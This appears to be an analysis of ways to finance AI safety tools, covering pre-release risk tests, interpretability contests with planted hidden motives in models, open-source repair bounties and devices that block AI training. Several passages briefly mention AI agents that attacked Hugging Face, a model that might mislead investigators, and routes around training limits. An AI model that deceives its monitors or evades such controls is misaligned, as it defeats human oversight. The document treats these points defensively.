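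CGD's proposal came with a list of schemes already designed by its author's research group, the Market Shaping Accelerator, which would cost $10 billion to $12 billion in total. The largest would reward a universal COVID-19 vaccine and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Others are for a vaccine that cuts methane from livestock, a test for infections in newborn babies, and $12 million worth of water-safety sensors. None is for an AI safety tool. This is weak evidence against such a scheme, since the group works mainly on health and development, but a donor who wanted one would have to start with the design. The list also includes estimates of the benefits of most of its products, such as more than $1,000 per dollar spent on the antivirals, but nobody has a comparable figure for interpretability.

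### Money from AI companies

The donors most likely to pay for AI safety tools own shares in AI companies. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the commitments around Anthropic after it listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gives the value of OpenAI's foundation.

| Source of money | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
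|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders, 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | The pledge is not binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $74 billion at $87.64 | Anthropic has announced no timetable for spending it |
| Anthropic staff, with the company's matching shares | $76 billion at about $95 | Most staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares before spring 2027 |
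| OpenAI's foundation, 26% of the company | $130 billion | Its value depends on OpenAI's |

A thousandth of the founders' pledge would pay the $100 million subsidy that even very doubtful investors wanted in the example above. But Anthropic's stock-market filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will get the money or when. Charities are not counting on a quick windfall, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Some staff may already have cash. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026.

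It is also unclear how much of this money would go to outside toolmakers. Olson reports that Anthropic plans to continue its in-house safety and interpretability research and cited AI's effects on workers as one possible use of the Public Benefit Fund.

If a promise is backed by shares, a fall in the share price can leave too little to pay it. A donor who had set aside $50 million of Anthropic stock at the end of its first day of trading would have held about $45 million two trading days later. A supplier would want the donor to sell the shares for cash, or to set aside many more than the promise required.

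### Who chooses what to reward

An evaluator that takes money from Anthropic's founders may have to publish bad news about Claude. The conflict of interest would remain even if the founders gave their shares away. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the seven would together control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and that each could give away 98% of their stake and keep a say in how to use that vote.

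Donations from ordinary staff raise a milder version of the problem. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post, argues that people who share a workplace, friends, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic will tend to fund similar things, without anybody planning it. The post also gives the obvious reply that Anthropic has thousands of employees with different opinions, and that drug company staff donate to critics of drug companies all the time. Nobody could test the post's prediction before the donations began.

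METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, accepts donations from AI company employees but not from senior decision-makers, and it keeps the total below half of its funding, according to *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. If other evaluators followed the same rule, they could not take money directly from Anthropic's founders.

Delaney admits that his remedy of clear rules and independent judges would only reduce the problem. Independent judges can stop a donor from choosing a friendly winner, but they have less power over the choice of target. A donor from Anthropic might sincerely believe in a type of test on which Claude happens to do well, and even the fairest judges would then reward tools that make Claude look good. Outsiders should therefore write the specification as well as judge the entries, and it would help if the money came from staff at several rival companies.

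### Does paying later save money?

Delaney thinks donors whose investments are growing fast could easily make their money go more than twice as far by paying later. One reader of his post objected that contestants may expect equally high returns.

Both are right about their own case, as a formula shows. If a team's investors spend C now and want a yearly return of i, and the funder earns f on its money until it pays T years later, the average cost of the prize in today's money is

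C × ((1 + i) / (1 + f))^T

A prize can cost a funder more or less than a grant, depending on what the funder's money earns before the prize is paid. If a tool costs $20 million to build, takes three years and has no customers, and its investors want 20% a year, the prize costs an average of $12.6 million in present value for a funder earning 40% a year, $20 million for one earning 20%, and $30.7 million for one earning 4%. A grant would cost $20 million. Paying later is therefore much cheaper for a donor whose AI shares keep rising fast, but more expensive for a government.

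The argument was probably strongest while Anthropic was private, because its staff held shares that most outsiders couldn't buy. Since November 2026 a contestant's investors have been able to buy the same shares, so they have less reason to accept a lower return. Expected growth of 40% a year also comes with a serious risk of loss, and a donor who takes that risk with the prize money makes the promise less believable.

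Paying later suits donors who cannot yet sell their shares. Anthropic employees could promise money now for a tool delivered in 2028, and private investors could finance the work until then, provided they trusted the donors not to change their minds.

### Slow schemes and moving targets

The pneumococcal AMC took about six years to get from proposal to first tender, although two of the vaccines were nearly finished. Economists proposed AMCs in 2004 and 2005, donors launched the programme in 2009, and it held its first tender in 2010. On that timetable, an AMC for AI safety tools proposed in 2026 would sign its first suppliers in 2032. An AMC that opened in 2022 would have been in design since 2016, before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A determined funder can move faster. The UK took about a year to get from its promise to buy AI chips to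 its first contracts.

Delay lowers investors' expected return when the tool they are funding may become unnecessary. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that something makes the tool for finding hidden motives unnecessary, in which case investors lose both the customers and the subsidy. The table again ignores the ordinary cost of waiting.

| Years until the tool is ready | Chance that people still need it | Chance that the funder gets a useful tool | Subsidy needed |
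|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | $50 million |
| 1 | 70% | 17.5% | $84 million |
| 3 | 34% | 8.6% | $203 million |
| 6 | 12% | 2.9% | $650 million |

The 30% is invented, but Delaney's warning that an interpretability prize could be out of date within a year suggests that it isn't extreme.

The funder could instead promise to pay for any tool that meets the specification, whether or not it is needed. The subsidy for a three-year project would then fall from $203 million to about $70 million. The funder's average cost would still be $17.4 million, because it would pay a smaller sum more often. A donor with limited funds might prefer this, and investors would not have to worry about whether the tool will be needed. But teams would have no reason to abandon a project if the tool was no longer needed.

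### Two prizes that nobody won

The Archon Genomics XPRIZE shows that a sponsor may cancel a prize if the market reaches its goal first. In 2006 XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first team that could read 100 human genomes within 30 days, for no more than $10,000 each and with at most one error per million letters of genetic code. According to Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize*, the organisers later lowered the price limit to $1,000, and only two teams signed up after recruitment began in 2011. XPRIZE cancelled the contest in August 2013, two weeks before the teams were due to start, according to Harvard Medical School's *Organizers Cancel Archon Genomics X Prize*.

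XPRIZE's founder, Peter Diamandis, wrote in HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation* that companies could already sequence a genome for under $5,000 in a few days, and had reached that point independently of the genomics contest. The blog Fight Aging!, in *Genomics X Prize Cancelled* (2013), called the prize a poor choice from the start because the field was already well funded and advancing quickly. The same objection would apply today to a prize for monitoring companies' AI agents.

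The market may not have met the whole specification. Diamandis gave figures for cost and speed but none for accuracy, and wrote that companies were "moving quickly towards" the goals. XPRIZE later said that the industry had already exceeded them. Companies compete hard on price, so cost was the goal they were most likely to meet without a prize. If XPRIZE had offered a separate reward for accuracy, which customers were slower to demand, it could have kept that reward and dropped the rest.

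Almost seven years after announcing the prize, XPRIZE had not signed agreements with entrants, so they had no claim on the $10 million, which it returned to the sponsors. A start-up that had raised money to compete would have had to explain this to its investors. A funder of AI safety tools could sign contracts at the start and promise to repay, say, a third of each team's verified costs if it cancelled because the market had moved on.

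The contest still produced something useful. To judge it, XPRIZE used money from the Templeton Foundation to create a method of checking the quality of a complete genome sequence, which Diamandis called the industry's first. An AI safety prize could similarly produce a good way of judging interpretability tools, which would be valuable even if nobody won.

The Google Lunar XPRIZE failed because it was too hard. Announced in 2007, it offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition pictures, with another $10 million for second place and special achievements. *Ex-Prize* (Wall, 2018) reports that the organisers extended the original 2012 deadline several times, until Google apparently refused to go beyond March 2018. None of the five finalists could launch by then.

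Google kept most of its prize money, since the contest paid out only a little over $6 million, for milestones. XPRIZE says the teams and their parent companies raised more than $300 million. Several teams stressed that the prize was not their main reason for existing, Wall reports. The head of one finalist, Moon Express, called it "a sweetener" in an article for Space News. The teams probably survived so many delays because they had other reasons to exist. A company that existed only to win an AI safety prize could not have waited an extra five years for it.

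XPRIZE overestimated the difficulty of one contest and underestimated that of the other, although sequencing and spaceflight were established fields. Such forecasts are harder in AI. In one year, new AI models helped the teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge more than double the share of planted flaws they patched.

### What cheap AI labour changes

AI can also help a prize or an AMC work faster. If AI agents do most of the programming, a team can respond to a new reward within weeks, without first raising money to hire engineers. In the race for a $10 million prize described earlier, each team spent $1 million and up to ten teams entered. If agents cut the cost to $100,000, up to a hundred teams would enter. Their total spending would still be $10 million, but they could try many more ideas, and researchers with no savings could more easily take part.

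Somebody would then have to judge a hundred entries. Delaney expects advanced AI to help with this, and sees that as a reason to promise prizes now instead of using scarce experts to assess grant applications. The funder could set the goal in 2026 and leave much of the checking to the models of 2028. But investors can't know how those models will judge, so they will discount the prize. The best AI judges will also probably come from the companies whose models the tools are meant to check. A funder could use judges from several developers and let entrants appeal to a human panel.

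The same cheap labour can turn a generous reward into a windfall. Suppose AI progress will cut the cost of building the $20 million tool to $2 million within a year. With the $50 million subsidy, a team that starts today only breaks even on average, while one that waits expects to gain $18 million. Fear of a rival may make a team start sooner, but one with no serious competitors will wait. The subsidy then achieves nothing, because expected sales of $7.5 million would be enough to justify building the tool for $2 million.

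If a year without the tool could do serious harm, the funder should promise a subsidy for building it quickly, one that expires after a year so that nobody gains by waiting. If a year's delay would do little harm, the funder can keep its money and see what AI makes cheap. Short promises suit software best. A secure computing cluster takes years to build even if the programming is almost free, so its supplier would need a longer promise.

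## Matching schemes to evaluation, interpretability and security tools

Nobody has tried most of these funding schemes on AI safety tools, so the designs in this section are inferred from other fields. Their prices and targets are invented except where they come from a source.

### Evaluation: topping up the price of independent tests

An advance market commitment (AMC) could pay outside groups to test, before a model is released, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio and a few other groups already know how to run such tests, so the fund would mainly buy more of them, on better terms. For each test a qualified evaluator completed, the developer would pay $100,000 and the fund would add $300,000. A fund of $50 million could support 166 tests. If developers released 20 advanced models a year, that would cover biological risk for about eight years, or three kinds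 of risk for almost three years.

A total price of $400,000 is in line with what the UK has paid for related work. Its AI Security Institute bought about 12 weeks of cyber evaluation, safeguard analysis and advice for £293,151 in early 2024, according to the government register Contracts Finder (2024). The company Faculty won a £298,630 contract that autumn to map ways of attacking selected AI systems, according to another Contracts Finder (2024) notice. At $1.35 to the pound, each contract was worth about $400,000. Neither was for one test of one model, so they are only a rough guide. Prices for single tests are hard to find because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes. If the top-up were published, new evaluators would at least know what they could earn.

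The fee also has to cover computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models once through nine tests of AI agents cost about $40,000, and estimates that eight runs would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Repeated trials are especially important when testing for dangerous abilities. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of five will probably fail a single trial, but it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. An evaluator on a fixed fee saves money by running fewer trials, so the specification should set a minimum number.

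A top-up for each test works less well for building hard new tests. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran it. If EquiStamp reported the flaws so maintainers could fix them, it would soon need new ones. A grant suits this expense better, because an evaluator with five possible customers might never earn it back.

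The specification must also cover access to the model. METR had three weeks of access to GPT-5 in 2025, while SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in 2026, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limits.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

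- With black-box access, evaluators send questions and read the answers. This may be enough for a minor update.
- Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers and substantial information about how it works. It suits a model with much greater abilities than the last one.
- White-box access opens up all the internals and lets evaluators retrain the model.

The fund could require developers to give evaluators grey-box access to every new flagship model, a version without safeguards, and the 20 business days that the EU's code considers appropriate for testing. If a developer withdrew, the evaluator should receive a cancellation fee for the staff time it had set aside.

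Testing just before release may also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. The fund should therefore also pay for tests of models that developers use only internally.

### Who chooses the tester and who sees the results

Developers usually choose their own testers, which can make the results unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

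The experiment covered 473 plants and put 233 of them under new rules. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, explains that auditors were assigned to these plants at random and earned a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

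This is stronger evidence than exists for most of the funding schemes, but the new rules changed several things at once, so the results don't show whether random assignment, central payment or rechecking helped most. Random assignment would also achieve less in AI because there are few evaluators to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on safety evaluations of advanced models. If only two or three groups can test for biological risk, a developer will have a good idea which one to expect.

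Central payment is easier to copy. Developers would pay their $100,000 into the fund, which would choose the evaluator and pay the whole fee. An evaluator with five equal customers gets 20% of its income from each. Rules for financial auditors often treat 10% or 15% from one client as a threat to independence. Under the fund, each developer would supply only 5% of the evaluator's income. The other 75% would come from the fund itself, so its donors should not include people with a large stake in the results, such as the founders of AI companies.

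Rechecking would use some of the money. If a second evaluator repeated one test in ten at the full $400,000 each, the fund could pay for about 147 tests and 14 repeats. Developers would have to keep the tested version of each model available, because a later version might behave differently.

Developers can also control what evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all outside assessors, in money or computing credits, and never makes payment depend on the results. But the contract excerpts OpenAI published treat an assessor's findings about unreleased models as confidential and require the company's written approval before publication. OpenAI says it checks reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published work after such a review. Even so, a developer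 with this power can delay unfavorable findings until after a release.

The fund could instead send each full report to the developer and a government institute on the same day, and publish a summary 30 days later. The developer could ask the evaluator to leave out trade secrets and dangerous details, and the evaluator could say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable. METR has already assessed Anthropic's cuts to a published risk report in this way, after reading the complete version.

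Investigations after an accident need even more independence. METR's study of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the computing free. METR also used an OpenAI model to read the agents' messages, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. A fund could keep a reserve for investigators to buy computing from another company.

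### Who would buy tests after the subsidy

Governments have begun to buy such tests, but on a small scale. The European Commission's AI Office chose a group led by the non-profit FAR.AI to develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks over three years (FAR.AI, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). SecureBio (2026), a member of the group, calls this its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US. The work is part of a six-part tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. That averages about €1.5 million per part, which over three years would pay for little more than one $400,000 test a year.

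The UK has spent more. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025, and Find a Tender, another government register, lists £5 million for research and evaluation support.

Under a 2026 law, California must certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. This gives evaluators a credential, but developers don't have to hire them because the system is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

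A levy on developers would be a steadier source of money. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists levies, insurers and pools run by regulators as alternatives to payment by the audited company, without recommending one. If developers had combined sales of $50 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $25 million a year, enough for 62 tests at full price.

Evaluators could also look for customers outside the leading developers. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a UK government scheme that will spend up to £100 million on new AI products from British start-ups and smaller companies. One of the scheme's first four challenges is to find ways to assess or reduce the risks of particular AI agents. Suppliers keep their intellectual property and can sell the product elsewhere. An evaluator could win a contract with its general testing skills, but the contract would not help pay for a virology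 test. The scheme may also fund some agent security that private investors would have backed anyway.

The most likely reason for an AMC for tests to fail is that developers would refuse access, or accept tests only for models they expected to pass. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access on evaluators' behalf and perhaps take on their legal liability at first. A sensible fund would sign access agreements with several developers before promising evaluators money.

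### Interpretability: grants first, then prizes

For interpretability, a funder could pay for a tool that finds hidden motives in AI models. An independent group, perhaps a government institute, would prepare 100 models. It would plant motives in 50 of them, using several methods, and give the other 50 similar training without a hidden motive. To win, a tool would have to identify at least half the motives and raise no more than five false alarms on the clean models.

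The judges need that many clean models to keep out poor tools. A tool that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have less than a 5% chance of staying within the false-alarm limit, while one that wrongly flags 5% would have a 96% chance. If the judges used only ten clean models and allowed one false alarm, the worse tool would pass 38% of the time.

Preparing the models would be affordable. Jane Street spent 20,000 chip hours on three large models, which comes to about $50,000 at $2.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face uses for a common AI chip. At that rate, 100 models of that size would cost about $1.7 million, and smaller models would cost much less. Governments could also contribute computing time. In a round that has now closed, Sovereign AI offered British start-ups up to a million hours each on national supercomputers and listed trust and assurance among its priorities.

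A prize for finding planted motives would probably attract few investors on its own. Anthropic's method missed a planted motive in most attempts, so a tool that found half of the motives in a contest would be a large advance. Nobody knows which approach could achieve that. Grants suit this stage better because researchers can change direction when an idea fails. A prize becomes more useful once several teams have prototypes that judges can compare.

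A funder that buys shares in a company like Goodfire may get its money back, and the company can pay its staff from sales. But the company's customers have little use for audits, and a Yozma-style option for investors would pull it further towards commercial work. The funder would need a contract requiring an affordable audit tool. Goodfire might have little reason to agree, because it already has plenty of private money.

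A funder with $20 million could start by making 40 grants of $150,000 and setting aside $4 million for preparing models and judging. The remaining $10 million would go to prizes, with $2 million for the first tool to find a quarter of the motives and $8 million for the first to find half. This split is a guess, and the funder should be open to revising it based on the results of the grants.

### Why the prize should not name a method

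Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, were until recently one of the most popular interpretability methods. An SAE tries to split a model's activations, its internal numbers, into features that people can understand. A feature might respond to mentions of a city, for example, or to flattery. Researchers train the SAE to make this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it from its features, and fᵢ is the strength of each feature. The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

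A funder could easily have based a prize on this formula, such as a reward for halving the reconstruction error with no more than 50 features active at a time. Anyone could have checked the result, but a smaller error would not have shown that the features helped an auditor find anything. Delaney cites the decline of SAEs as a reason to doubt prizes for particular approaches.

Such a prize would have penalised the teams that adapted fastest. A team that switched to Anthropic's more successful method could not have entered, because that method produces sentences instead of a list of features. A rule that rewarded finding motives would have let supporters of SAEs and of Anthropic's method compete on equal terms. The funder should review that rule every year, because it could also become outdated if planted motives turn out to be a poor guide to those that arise by accident.

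The most likely later users are developers' own audit teams and outside evaluators. Government purchasing could increase demand. FAS suggests that US agencies count poor interpretability as a cost when they compare AI systems. If an agency added $1 million to the price of a system it could not interpret, a $10.5 million system with good interpretability would beat a $10 million system without it. Ranking systems this way is difficult for now, but contest results might help.

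But a tool could win the prize and still be unusable by outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, get access to the internals of advanced models. The non-profit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, has tested a secure way to provide this access, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The evaluation fund could help by paying a larger top-up for tests that include the model's internals. This would give evaluators a reason to buy interpretability tools and make it cheaper for developers to allow their use.

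### Security: pay for repairs, not more discoveries

Tools that find software flaws need little subsidy, since OpenAI, Google and several start-ups already sell them. Fixing the flaws is slower. Of the 87 flaws that FuzzingBrain and the winning team from the AI Cyber Challenge had found in open-source projects, 42 still had no fix when Woeste reported on them in 2026. The sample is small, and some of the flaws had probably been reported only recently, but it suggests that maintainers' time is now the main limit.

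If AI tools report 300 flaws a month to projects that can deal with 100, the backlog grows by 200 a month. Paying people to find more flaws would only make it grow faster. A funder could instead pay for each repair that maintainers accept:

1. Whoever submits a repair puts down a $1,000 deposit.
2. The maintainers get $1,000 for reviewing the repair, whether or not they accept it. If they earned money only by accepting repairs, they would have a reason to be lenient.
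3. If they accept it, the fund returns the deposit, pays for the review and pays the submitter $3,000.
4. If they reject it, the deposit pays for the review.

A submitter whose repairs succeed 60% of the time would gain an average of $1,400 per attempt, before the cost of the work. A submitter with a 20% success rate would lose an average of $200 per attempt, which should discourage people from flooding maintainers with careless AI-written patches. A $10 million fund could pay for 2,500 accepted repairs, though it might have to offer more for difficult ones.

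Maintainers can miss mistakes, so the fund should hold back part of each payment for a few months and have experts recheck a sample of the repairs. It should pay only for repairing flaws in code that existed before the scheme began, so that nobody can add a flaw and then collect the reward for removing it. The scheme's most likely failure is that it attracts thousands of easy repairs while serious flaws remain unfixed, so payments should rise with the severity of the flaw.

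Companies that depend on the software would be the natural buyers later, but each can wait for another to pay, so the repair fund may have to be permanent.

### Protecting model weights: three schemes in sequence

For model weights, the product could be the still unbuilt hardware module that *AI Security Priorities* proposed. It needs a prototype, a first customer and a production line, and each of these calls for a different scheme:

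1. Three teams receive grants of $3 million each to build prototypes.
2. The funder promises to buy 1,000 modules at $20,000 each from the first team whose prototype withstands a long attack by hired experts.
3. Once that team has the order, a guarantor covers half of a lender's losses on a $30 million loan for a production line.

The funder would lose $9 million if every prototype failed, and would spend $29 million on grants and modules if one worked. The guarantee would cost another $750,000 on average, assuming a 10% chance of default and a lender that could recover half of the loan. Offering the guarantee at the beginning would be much riskier, because the borrower would not yet have a working product or a customer.

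The purchase price should account for the earlier grant, or the funder will pay for the same research twice. Before ordering the modules, the funder should also arrange for a developer or a government to install them, so that they will be used.

Protecting a whole data centre would cost far more than the modules because it would also require guarded buildings, vetted staff and secure networks. If the extra security added 5% to the price of a $10 billion data centre, it would cost $500 million, ten times as much as the evaluation fund. The first grants should pay for a costed design. Philanthropists could perhaps fund a small demonstration cluster, but developers or governments would have to pay for anything larger, and they may refuse if the extra protection slows their work.

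### Devices that let chips run AI but not train it

Delaney suggests a purchase commitment for devices that could help governments verify a limit on AI training. He notes that the AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for fitting them to existing data centres.

One possible device would limit how quickly groups of chips exchange data, because training a large model usually requires much more of this traffic than running one. A specification could require the device to slow large training runs at least a hundredfold, slow ordinary use by no more than 5%, and reveal any attempt to tamper with it. Independent engineers could measure the speeds, and hired attackers could try to get around the limits.

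The attackers should look beyond the device. In some kinds of training, a model attempts tasks many times and then learns from the results. A restricted data centre could run the attempts and send the results to another site, where the model would learn from them.

The larger problem is follow-on demand. Data centre owners have no commercial reason to make their chips less useful, so they would probably buy the devices only if a law or an international agreement required it. A promise to buy devices for 100,000 chips at $500 each would cost $50 million, and without such a requirement the devices might go unused.

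A prize for a working prototype, followed by an order for 1,000 devices, would be a better start. The order would cost only $500,000 and allow a realistic trial. The funder could add an annual fee for adapting the design to new chips, much as the NHS pays to keep antibiotics available. Governments could then act sooner if they agreed to limit training. That might justify the cost even if the devices had no ordinary customers, but private investors would then need to earn their return from the prize and the fee.

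| Tool | What the funder pays for | Who checks | Who might buy later | Best-fitting scheme | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test of biological risk | Each completed test with enough time and access | A second evaluator, which repeats one test in ten | Governments, and developers that must comply with EU rules | AMC that tops up the price, with grants for new tests | Developers refuse access |
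| Tool for finding hidden motives | Finding planted motives with few false alarms | The independent group that planted them | Evaluators and developers' audit teams | Grants, then prizes | The tool misses motives that nobody planted, or outsiders can't use it on real models |
| Tool for finding software flaws | Nothing | Customers | Businesses that write software | No subsidy | A subsidy would add to the backlog of repairs |
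| Repair of open-source software | Each accepted repair | Maintainers, then experts who recheck a sample | Companies that use the software, if they share the cost | Payment per accepted repair | Easy repairs crowd out serious ones |
| Hardware module for protecting weights | Prototypes, then modules that withstand attack | Hired attackers | AI developers and governments | Grant, purchase commitment, then loan guarantee | Developers reject the cost or the loss of speed |
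| Device that blocks training | A prototype, then a small trial order | Independent engineers and hired attackers | Governments, or data centres that have to comply with a law | Prize, small purchase and annual fee | No government ever requires it |
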